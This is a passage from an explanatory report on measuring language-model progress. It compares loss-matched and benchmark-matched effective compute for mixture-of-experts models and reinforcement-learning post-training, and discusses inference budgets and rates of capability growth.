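Post-training also helps some tasks much more than others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 7,000 open models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. Base models were already close to this level on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on hard competition mathematics and on following instructions.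 A curve fitted to base models would therefore predict a post-trained model's knowledge scores fairly accurately but greatly underestimate its mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning in particular can raise scores without changing the pretraining loss.

The level that the best models reach also rose by different amounts on different benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, for models with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better pretraining data probably contributed to both increases, so they don't isolate the effect of post-training.

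### Which changes of recipe keep the relation

For base models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer, the relation between loss and average benchmark score stays largely the same across model sizes, token counts and optimizer settings. The Mamba results suggest that it can also hold across some changes of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues used the same data and tokenizer for LSTMs and transformers, so the gains they measured at equal loss may carry over fairly well to average benchmark scores. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because their loss improves more than their reasoning does.

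The relation breaks when the training data changes, and choosing better data is one of the main ways developers improve their recipes. Magic and DeepSeek used different data and different training methods, so Magic's 48-fold saving on private code gives little indication of how much compute it would save on a particular benchmark. Fine-tuning makes the comparison harder still, because its effects can differ even between two models trained on the same data.

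Developers can remeasure the relation for each new data set. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that as few as eight models trained on new data, combined with an existing loss curve, could give good predictions of loss. Predicting benchmark scores takes more compute. Gadre's team used about 11 times as much compute to fit the curve from loss to average error as to fit the loss curve, and its predictions for individual tasks were still often poor.

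## Mixture-of-experts models gain more in loss than in reasoning

Mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models, store far more parameters than they use on any one token. This lets them reach a given loss with much less compute, but a sparse model and a dense model with the same loss can be good at different things.

### Routing

Each layer of a dense transformer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token's vector with the same parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router multiplies the token's vector x by learned weights to get a score s_i for each expert. It selects the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

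y = Σ g_i × FFN_i(x), where g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j)

Both sums run over the selected experts only. If k is 2 and the top two scores are 1 and 0, those experts get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the other experts are not run for this token. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, because otherwise the router may send nearly all tokens to a few experts.

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a single token, and its total parameters also include the experts that the token skips. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, a test model that the team built at the Chinese company Ant Group. In each sparse layer, a token passes through 12 of 384 selectable experts, plus one that every token uses. The model has 17.5 billion total parameters, but only 0.85 billion are active.

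Doubling the number of experts nearly doubles total parameters but barely changes compute per token, since the only extra work is computing more router scores. The added parameters give the model more room to store what it learns, so loss falls. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) added experts to a dense model with 223 million parameters and a loss of 1.636, using one expert per token. The loss fell to 1.505 with 1.1 billion total parameters and to 1.427 with 14.7 billion, so most of the improvement had come by 1.1 billion.

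FLOP counts leave out the memory that holds idle experts and the traffic between chips. If memory is the scarce resource, the fair comparison is with a dense model with the same total parameters, which is much harder to beat. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, made both comparisons in models with fewer than 25 million parameters. The sparse model's loss was 1.579, against 1.655 for a dense model with the same active parameters and 1.561 for one with the same total. For effective compute, the relevant comparison is the one with equal active parameters, because idle parameters use no FLOP.

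### How much compute sparsity saves at equal loss

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to put sparse and dense models on one scale. They treated parameter count and compute per token as separate variables and derived an "effective parameter count", a single measure of size along which all their models improved at the same rate.

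Tian and colleagues measure compute directly. Their "efficiency leverage" (EL) is the compute that a dense model needs divided by the compute that a sparse model needs to reach the same loss, which is a compute-equivalent gain with a dense reference family. They trained more than 300 models and fitted

EL = Â^(a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G)

A is the share of experts that each token activates, and Â is approximately A + 0.016, which corrects for diminishing returns at extreme sparsity. G measures how finely the layer is divided into experts (twice the model's width divided by the expert's width). The fitted constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. Taking log C to base 10 and log G to base 2 reproduces the team's predictions.

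For A = 3.1%, G = 12 and 10^22 FLOP, Â is 0.047 and the exponent is 1.23 − 1.67 − 0.20 ≈ −0.65, so the leverage is about 7.2. For the same design, the leverage is 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP and 11.5 at 10^24, but the experiments behind the fit stopped at 3 × 10^20. To test the extrapolation, the team trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses differed by about 0.01, although the dense model used seven times as much compute.

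Clark's team concluded that the advantage of sparse models fades with size. Tian and colleagues attribute this result to the fixed training set that Clark's team used. They estimate that the best training set for a budget of 10^22 FLOP is about 180 billion tokens for a dense model and 320 billion for a sparse one, so a fixed supply of text holds sparse models back more as they grow. This explanation is plausible, and it means that whether the gain grows or shrinks with scale depends on how developers choose the amount of data.

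Loss alone gives developers a reason to keep adding experts. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, studied how to split a budget between more parameters and more compute per token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) refits their law to new training runs:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

Here N is total parameters, D is training tokens, S is sparsity, and the other symbols are fitted constants unrelated to those in the leverage formula. The two terms with S let the loss depend on how many parameters are idle as well as on the total. At all five budgets examined, the best model at higher sparsity had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. Fewer active parameters means less computation per token, which several studies suggest hurts reasoning.

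### Knowledge and reasoning at similar loss

*Switch Transformers* includes a useful comparison between two models with similar loss, Switch-Base and T5-Large. Switch-Base is a sparse model that uses the same compute per token as T5-Base, a dense Google model, but reaches a slightly lower loss than the larger T5-Large. All three trained on the same amount of text, and the team then fine-tuned them on each task. TriviaQA tests factual recall. SuperGLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks that the paper uses to measure reasoning. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun-like blank refers to, which usually takes some common sense.

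| | T5-Base (dense) | Switch-Base (sparse) | T5-Large (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per sequence, 10^9 FLOP | 124 | 124 | 425 |
| Loss after 500,000 training steps | 1.556 | 1.306 | 1.350 |
| TriviaQA | 24.5 | 30.7 | 29.5 |
| SuperGLUE | 75.1 | 79.5 | 82.7 |
| WinoGrande | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.1 |

Sparsity improved results in every row of the table. Based on its loss, Switch-Base should have at least matched T5-Large, but it did so only on factual recall.

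The largest models showed the same split. At equal compute per token, Switch-XXL had a lower loss than the dense T5-XXL and scored higher on TriviaQA (47.5 against 42.9) but lower on SuperGLUE (87.5 against 89.3). This comparison is less controlled, because the fine-tuned Switch-XXL had trained on only about half as much text as T5-XXL. Fedus and colleagues plotted score against loss for many models and found that dense models often scored higher on SuperGLUE at a given loss, mainly at large sizes, but they cautioned that more data was needed to confirm the pattern.

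### Five implied computes for one model

*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) reports enough results to calculate a sparse model's implied compute by several measures. The Meta team trained six dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four sparse models with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion, all on 300 billion tokens. The sparse model with 52 billion parameters used 1.30 × 10^21 FLOP.

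To find the dense compute that corresponds to a result t, the team takes the dense models just below and just above t and interpolates on a logarithmic scale:

C* = C_lo × (C_hi/C_lo)^r, with r = (t − t_lo)/(t_hi − t_lo)

On held-out text from the same sources as the training data, the sparse model has a perplexity of 9.58. The neighbouring dense models have perplexities of 9.82 (17.12 × 10^21 FLOP) and 8.97 (32.67 × 10^21 FLOP). So r is 0.24/0.85 = 0.28, and C* is 17.12 × (32.67/17.12)^0.28 ≈ 20.5, in units of 10^21 FLOP. Dividing by 1.30 gives a gain of 15.8.

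The same steps work for the other measures. The Pile covers 22 kinds of text, mostly unlike the training data, and OpenBookQA consists of school science questions. Compute is again in units of 10^21 FLOP.

| Yardstick | Sparse model | Dense model below | Dense model above | Implied compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, same sources as training data | 9.58 | 9.82 at 17.12 | 8.97 at 32.67 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
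| Perplexity, The Pile | 11.40 | 12.36 at 3.57 | 10.97 at 7.08 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (knowledge) | 51.0% | 49.6% at 7.08 | 51.8% at 17.12 | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 64.9% | 58.4% at 3.57 | 65.9% at 7.08 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| WinoGrande (reasoning) | 57.4% | 54.2% at 1.06 | 58.1% at 3.57 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The gain of 9.6 on OpenBookQA, the knowledge test, is the least reliable figure. The test has only about 500 questions, so the sparse model's score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is enough to move the implied compute gain between 3 and 22. The neighbouring models in the sparse family, with 15 and 207 billion parameters, both have gains of about 2.5 on this test, so 9.6 is probably too high by chance. The WinoGrande result is steadier, with gains of 1.6 and 1.4 for the same two models. Their gains on HellaSwag are 5.0 and 4.0.

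Much of the gap between loss and reasoning also depends on which loss is used. The model's average score on six tasks implies a gain of 3.9, close to the 4.4 implied by its loss on The Pile and far from the 15.8 implied by its loss on familiar text. Loss on unfamiliar text is therefore a fair guide to this model's average performance, though it still overstates the WinoGrande gain by a factor of two. On a set of mathematics problems within The Pile, the largest sparse model's perplexity was 7.63, barely better than the 7.66 of a dense model with slightly less compute.

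For Switch-Base, the interpolation gives a gain of 5.5 by loss, 2.0 by SuperGLUE and 1.9 by WinoGrande. The gain by TriviaQA is at least 3.4, because Switch-Base outscored the larger of the two dense models. TriviaQA is a purer test of knowledge than OpenBookQA, so this result is better evidence that recall benefits more than reasoning.

Fine-tuning can erase the gain. After Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned the 52-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, it scored 51.4%, barely above the smallest dense model's 50.6%. That score corresponds to about 0.4 × 10^21 FLOP of dense training, or a gain of 0.3. The fine-tuning settings may explain most of this result, because the team used the same settings for sparse and dense models, and Switch-Base did well when fine-tuned with much higher dropout inside its experts.

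### Why experts might help memory more

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason for the split. Its reasoning problem is a simple one: decide whether a graph, which is a set of points joined by edges, has a two-step path from a given start to a given destination. A model that reads the list of edges has to find out whether any point is joined to both the start and the destination.

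In a one-layer transformer, attention has to compress everything relevant about the edges into a single vector before the experts process it. If the vector is too narrow, some of the information is lost, and later processing can't recover it. The proof works for any function applied after attention, so it covers any number of experts. The required width grows almost in proportion to the number of points, V, and a dense transformer of width V can solve the problem.

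A dense layer of width V has on the order of V² parameters. If the sparse model has the same total parameters as the dense one, a sparse layer with K experts can only be about V/√K wide. Once K exceeds roughly the square of the logarithm of the input length, the sparse model is too narrow.

Memorisation works differently. Suppose a model has to learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random sequences. There are 2^n possible ways to label them, so a dense model needs roughly n parameters to be able to represent any of them, and it uses all of these on every input. A sparse model can instead have its router divide the sequences among K experts, each of which memorises about n/K of them. The router itself takes about Km parameters, where m is the model's width, so the number of active parameters is about

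n/K + Km

The number of active parameters is smallest when K = √(n/m), where it is about 2√(nm). For a billion sequences and a width of 1,000, that is about two million active parameters, compared with a billion for the dense model, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The theorem about graphs shows that experts can't replace width. It is limited evidence against sparse models, because a dense model that is too narrow fails for the same reason. The theorem also covers only a single layer that must answer without intermediate steps, while real models have dozens of layers and can write such steps out.

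Experiments with 12-layer models fit the theory well. When the team trained models to memorise phone books of invented names and numbers, capacity depended on total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. On finding shortest paths in new 50-point graphs, accuracy depended mainly on active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

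The team then trained larger models, with up to 2.1 billion parameters, on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. How sparse models fared depended on what was held equal:

| Held equal | Knowledge tests | Commonsense and mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Keep improving as experts are added | Level off as experts are added |
| Total parameters | Sparse about equal to dense | Sparse worse |
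| Perplexity | Sparse better | Sparse about equal to dense |

The last row is the most relevant to effective compute, and it supports a weaker claim than the paper's title. In these models, the gain estimated by matching loss was about right for reasoning and too low for knowledge. The comparison at equal total parameters provides little evidence about effective compute, because the dense models in it used far more compute.

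Jelassi and colleagues also found signs that sparse models memorise mathematics problems. Above about 159 million parameters, sparse models had a larger gap than dense models between accuracy on training problems and accuracy on new ones.

### Too many experts for the data

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* that adding experts can make reasoning worse. They trained sparse models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active per token. With the number of active experts fixed, adding experts steadily lowered the pretraining loss and improved results on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but scores on school mathematics problems rose at first and then fell.

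This is a serious problem for loss-matched effective compute. Beyond the turning point, the compute implied by loss keeps rising while the compute implied by mathematics score falls, so the two measures rank models in opposite orders. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern on programming tests.

Two quantities seemed to determine reasoning. At the same pretraining loss, models that used more experts per token reasoned better. Reasoning also peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this data set. With many more parameters, each expert is trained on too little text. Sparser models were still better at small active sizes, and denser models became better only as active compute grew.

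To test whether later stages could close the gap, the team took a majority vote over 128 answers to each problem and, in a separate test, applied reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. Both methods raised scores, but neither closed the gap, and the rise and fall remained. As the number of votes increased, the decline shrank for models using eight experts per token and grew for models using two. Activating extra experts only when answering didn't help either. The reinforcement learning lasted only 105 steps, and the pattern after it changed somewhat when the team removed related problems from the pretraining data. Much longer reinforcement learning might still close the gap.

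The figure of 20 tokens per parameter may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Jelassi's models had at least 30 tokens per total parameter and showed no reasoning deficit at equal loss. Artetxe's 52-billion-parameter model had about 6, and Switch-XXL had just over 1. But Switch-Base had almost 80 and still did worse than T5-Large, perhaps because it used less than a third as much compute on each token. The figure of 20 probably isn't universal either, since Nakamura and colleagues kept the training set fixed and expect that more data could favour sparser models even for reasoning.

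Other results fit the pattern less well. *DECO* (2026) reports a small sparse model with slightly worse perplexity than its dense counterpart (30.14 against 29.76) but higher task accuracy. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), loss on benchmark answers loosely follows pretraining loss for models with up to a billion active parameters. But accuracy was close to chance on every benchmark except HellaSwag, so these models were too weak for a test of reasoning.

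The division between knowledge and reasoning is rough. Nakamura's team classes HellaSwag as memorisation, while Jelassi's classes it as common sense. Results also vary among reasoning tests. Ling-mini-beta and the dense 6.1-billion-parameter model had nearly the same loss, but Ling-mini-beta, the sparse model, scored higher on competition mathematics (29.8 against 23.7) and lower on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). Its averages over all the mathematics tests and all the programming tests were slightly higher than the dense model's. A single "reasoning" multiplier for this model would hide most of this variation.

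### Leading models are sparse and reason well

Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all use mixtures of experts, as do many of the strongest models released since. Developers rely on sparsity in models they sell for mathematics and programming, which suggests that it isn't bad for reasoning.

This is good evidence against the claim that sparse models can't reason. A model with tens of billions of active parameters, many layers and room to write out its steps can reason very well, whatever the limits of a narrow one-layer network. The evidence also suggests that sparsity is worth the money. A gain of a factor of 2.2 on reasoning cuts training compute by more than half, which a developer would welcome even if the gain in loss were a factor of 15.

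The size of the reasoning gain is unknown because nobody has published a comparison between a leading sparse model and a matching dense model trained on the same data. Leading models also go through far more reinforcement learning than any model in these studies, so their final scores don't isolate the effect of the architecture. Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart are the closest to such a pair, but at a small fraction of the scale.

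Much of the difficulty comes from using dense models as the reference. If the reference models are also sparse, with a similar share of active experts and a similar number of tokens per total parameter, the extra recall from sparsity raises the reference curve too. The compute implied by loss should then be closer to the compute implied by reasoning.

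## Reinforcement learning raises scores while loss stays the same

Architecture is one reason models with equal loss get different scores. Post-training can create much bigger differences, and loss-matched effective compute excludes the effects of post-training by definition.

Suppose a developer pretrains a base model b and then uses reinforcement learning to turn it into a finished model p. The loss comes from the base model in both cases, so

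C*(p) = g⁻¹(L(b)) = C*(b)

The gain from post-training is C*(p)/C*(b), which equals 1 however much the finished model has improved. Counting the compute spent on post-training even lowers the recipe's compute-equivalent gain. If the base model used 10^25 FLOP and had a compute-equivalent gain of 4, another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning would leave the implied compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP and lower the compute-equivalent gain to 3.3.

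Measuring the finished model's loss instead wouldn't solve the problem. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions, which tends to make it worse at predicting how an arbitrary web page or source file continues. The compute implied by its loss could then fall while its abilities grew. Letting the model reason before it predicts doesn't seem to help either. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

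### Kaplan's paired figures

In the December 4, 2026 post, Kaplan pairs the pretraining losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss, on the developer's own scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 127 |
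| o1 (OpenAI) | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not. "Claude 3.6" is an informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

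o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. For scale, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models gained about 15 points a year on the public index after April 2024, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress. The two indexes may use different benchmarks, but both give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

Converting OpenAI's losses into implied compute requires knowing the irreducible loss on its test code, which nobody has published. It must be below 0.732, the loss of an unreleased OpenAI model. Using the Chinchilla exponent and an irreducible loss between 0.5 and 0.7, GPT-4.5's implied compute is 1.6 to 2.6 times GPT-4o's, while o3's is only 3–7% higher than GPT-4o's. These estimates are rough because the exponent comes from different text and older models.

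How much of the AECI difference comes from reinforcement learning depends on whether the models share a base. GPT-4o and o1 seem to, since their losses are identical. o3's loss is slightly lower, which fits Epoch AI's suggestion that OpenAI may have built it on GPT-4.1 instead. Equal loss doesn't prove that two base models are equally good, so some of the improvement could still come from pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, which seems right given how little the loss changed.

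The figures also show that better pretraining helps. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without any reasoning training. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

Anthropic's 2026 models show a closer match between loss and score:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
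| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Scores in the table rise as loss falls, except for the August model. It has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower, and it scores 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.2, whose loss is almost the same. But Anthropic was presumably improving its post-training at the same time as its base models, so the close match between loss and score in the other models doesn't show how much of the increase in AECI came from lower loss.

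### Why the companies' losses aren't comparable

GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 aren't directly comparable, because each company used its own text and its own units. The units alone could produce the threefold gap, since a loss of 0.9 nats per token equals 0.3 nats per byte if the average token is three bytes long.

Converting both figures to bits per byte would not correct for the difference in text, and in Magic's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss varied more than threefold depending on the text. A fair comparison would require someone with access to both companies' base models to run them on the same text, and neither company could have used that text in training.

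AECI has a smaller problem of the same kind. 机器之心 points out that Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at their public settings, so a small difference in AECI between a Claude model and an OpenAI model may reflect the settings. None of this affects the main finding, because each company's losses are on a single scale and the scores rose while the losses hardly changed.

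### What post-training is worth in training compute

Matching on benchmark scores allows researchers to express an improvement from post-training as a multiple of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt, before the first reasoning models. They reviewed five kinds of technique:

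- tool use, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser
- prompting methods
- scaffolding, which is software that calls a model repeatedly and organises its work
- solution selection, where the model produces several answers and the system picks one
- generating data for further training

These techniques helped with different tasks, so the team compared them by compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve benchmark scores by the same amount. The gain was more than fivefold for most of the techniques and more than 20-fold for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The team ran no experiments of its own. Some of the techniques, such as better prompts, involve no training, so the figures show how much developers could improve a model after pretraining, and only part of that improvement comes from post-training in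 the strict sense.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the same idea to reasoning models. For OpenAI's models, it used the GPT series as the reference family. Epoch AI paired each reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o, and divided the reasoning model's implied compute by the ordinary model's training compute.

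On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a gain of about 9x over GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training most likely added less than 20% to total training compute. If so, the gain would still be at least 7.5x after counting that compute.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training. Kaplan has since published equal losses for the two models, which support this assumption. Across both companies and three benchmarks, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Results on other benchmarks suggest that the gain is close to 1 on some tasks.

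| Benchmark | Task | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | About 9 for o1 over GPT-4o |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition-style mathematics | For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens for thinking, four times its gain on GPQA Diamond |
| MATH level 5 | Hard school competition mathematics | Smaller than on Mock AIME for the GPT models, larger for Claude |
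| GeoBench | Working out where a photo was taken | Barely any improvement in score |
| Lech Mazur's Writing | Creative fiction | Barely any improvement in score |

Epoch AI also compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on all the benchmarks for which it had suitable pairs. Reasoning models scored essentially no higher on about 10% of the benchmarks, and more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

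Gains from reasoning probably vary partly because a program can check a mathematical answer and reward the model for it, while fiction is harder to grade. Developers have also put a lot of effort into mathematics. But these explanations don't account for o1 beating GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, even though GPT-4.5 was known for good writing and probably used more training compute. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with checkable answers, so the 10% figure probably understates the share of real tasks that gain little from reasoning.

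Converting scores to compute also adds variation. On a logistic curve with a floor of zero, a rise in score from 30% to 70% corresponds to a 7-fold gain in effective compute if the steepness k is 2, and about a 50-fold gain if k is 1. The same improvement in score therefore converts to a larger compute gain on a benchmark where extra pretraining helps less. Models without reasoning training have improved slowly on Mock AIME, so reasoning training may show a large gain there partly because extra pretraining helps so little.

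Better pretraining recipes also distort the curve. The later GPT models used both more compute and better recipes than the earlier ones. The slope of the fitted curve combines both effects, so it is steeper than it would be for one fixed recipe. Epoch AI acknowledges that this lowers the estimated gain from reasoning.

Kaplan's AECI figures allow a rough check. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9.6 points, as it did between the two smaller Llama 3.1 models, then o1's 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o corresponds to about a 40-fold compute gain, and Claude 3.7's 7.6-point lead over Claude 3.6 to about a 6-fold gain. Both fall within Epoch AI's range. But between the two larger Llama models, a tenfold increase added only 3.7 points, which would imply gains of about 15,000-fold and 110-fold. All the reasoning models here score well above the best Llama 3.1 model, so the estimates depend almost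 entirely on how the curve continues beyond the data.

Epoch AI suggests that reasoning was plausibly a bigger innovation than the transformer, at least on these benchmarks. This is hard to judge from the numbers because Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain by matching loss, and their estimate grows with scale. Measured by loss, reasoning training would have a gain of 1, meaning no improvement.

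### When no larger base model would match

A more basic objection is that reinforcement learning may give a model abilities that no realistic amount of pretraining would. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts reinforcement learning among the changes that are important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

If a small model with reinforcement learning gets the same score as a larger model without it, the ratio of their training compute is meaningful. The ratio stops being meaningful when no such larger model exists. For example, base models of every size tried so far may fail at tasks that require operating a computer for an hour. The reference curve of score against compute then stays near zero, so it gives no finite compute value for the small model's score.

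In some cases, the formula gives a number that nobody could check. Epoch AI notes that a very large gain may imply a training run that needs more text than exists. Developers could generate synthetic text, but this would probably change the scaling curve. A gain of 3 is therefore fairly reliable if larger base models also improve on the benchmark, while a gain of 100 mostly means that pretraining would have been an impractical way to get the same result.

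### Loss as a measure of potential

Pachocki's view of pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence suggests a defence of loss as a yardstick: loss measures a base model's potential, and post-training determines how much of it shows up in the finished model. The score then depends on two variables,

S = h(L, R)

where R stands for the amount and quality of post-training. Lower loss raises the score for any fixed R, and better post-training raises it for any fixed L. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differ mainly in L, while GPT-4o and o1 differ mainly in R.

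Kaplan's figures are compatible with this view, which also explains why both companies find loss useful for judging a base model before reinforcement learning.

Developers can also trade pretraining for post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. A ranking by pretraining alone could easily put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

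A base model's potential is hard to determine because it depends on what developers know how to do after pretraining. Nobody could have predicted from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss in June 2024 that a model with the same loss would score 10.5 points more by February 2025. A better method of reinforcement learning would raise the potential of every existing base model without changing its loss. At best, developers could use loss to rank base models by potential, but not to predict how well any of them could eventually perform.

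Even ranking models by loss works only if models with lower loss perform better after identical post-training. Nakamura and colleagues ran a small test of this. After a short run of reinforcement learning, their sparsest models still did worse at school mathematics despite their lower loss. The studies of weight decay and very long pretraining found similar exceptions after fine-tuning. A convincing test would apply the same long reinforcement learning run to several large base models with different losses. Leading developers could do this, and the results would be more informative than another comparison of released products.

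Post-training may also help strong base models more than weak ones. If so, its gain would grow with scale, like the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, and the 9-fold gain measured for GPT-4o would underestimate the gain for a better base model.

### Holding inference compute fixed

Reasoning models also generate much more text before they answer. In Epoch AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Some of the gain therefore comes from generating 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer, not from better training.

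Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so the effects of training and thinking can be separated. Epoch AI divided the gain with extended thinking by the gain without it and found that training and thinking contributed about equally. The split is on a logarithmic scale, so in a tenfold total gain, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2. This probably slightly overstates the contribution of training, because even with extended thinking off, the model wrote more tokens than its predecessor.

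A cleaner method is to fix inference compute before comparing models. Generating an answer of T tokens with a model that has N active parameters takes roughly 2NT FLOP.

1. Choose a budget in FLOP per question.
2. Let every model, including the reference family, use the budget as well as it can. A reasoning model might write one long answer, while an older model might answer 20 times and submit its most common answer.
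3. Fit the reference curve to the scores at that budget, and use it to find the new model's implied compute.
4. Repeat with other budgets, because the gain may change.

In an invented example, a developer tests a model on a benchmark before and after reinforcement learning. The benchmark has a floor of zero and a curve with k = 2 at both budgets. The model's parameter count stays the same, so equal numbers of tokens mean equal inference compute.

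| | 1,000 tokens per question | 20,000 tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 70% |
| Gain from training at this budget | 2.1 | 4.7 |

Comparing the old model's short answers with the new model's long ones gives a gain of 7.0, which overstates the gain from training at either answer length. There is no single correct way to divide the 7.0 between training and longer answers, because reinforcement learning teaches the model to make good use of a long answer. Training accounts for 2.1 and longer answers for 3.3 if training is counted first, but 4.7 and 1.5 if longer answers are counted first. Epoch AI's even split corresponds to counting training first, and the other order might have given training a larger share.

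Ordinary comparisons don't hold inference compute fixed either. If parameters grow as the square root of training compute, a model trained with ten times as much compute has 3.2 times as many parameters and uses 3.2 times as much compute per token. If the smaller model is trained to reason and matches the larger one by writing 30 times as many tokens, its answers use about 9.5 times as much compute as the larger model's, rather than the 30 times that the token count alone would suggest.

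Researchers comparing training recipes should give every model the same inference budget and report results at several budgets. To find out what a model can do for a particular user, they should use the largest budget that user could afford, though the result will then measure training and inference together.

Outsiders often can't calculate the inference compute of the leading closed models because they don't know N, but they can use price instead. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses historical prices for running benchmarks and finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. The price of reaching a given score still fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for frontier models on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Cheaper hardware, economic forces and better algorithms each explain part of that fall. A fixed price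 therefore buys more inference compute each year, so comparing models at equal price would still credit training with some improvements that came from other sources.

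## How fast AI progresses under each definition

Estimates of how fast AI is improving, and of when it sped up, depend on the measure used. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster in 2024, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster only in early 2026.

### Benchmark scores sped up in 2024

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

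These results use the same index but different baselines. The first compares reasoning models with other models (a ratio of 2.3), and the second compares an earlier period with a later one (a ratio of 1.9). April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning can't have caused a break at exactly that point. The date is probably just imprecise, because few models set a new record and the 90% interval for GPT-4's score alone is nine points wide, about eight months of progress at the later rate.

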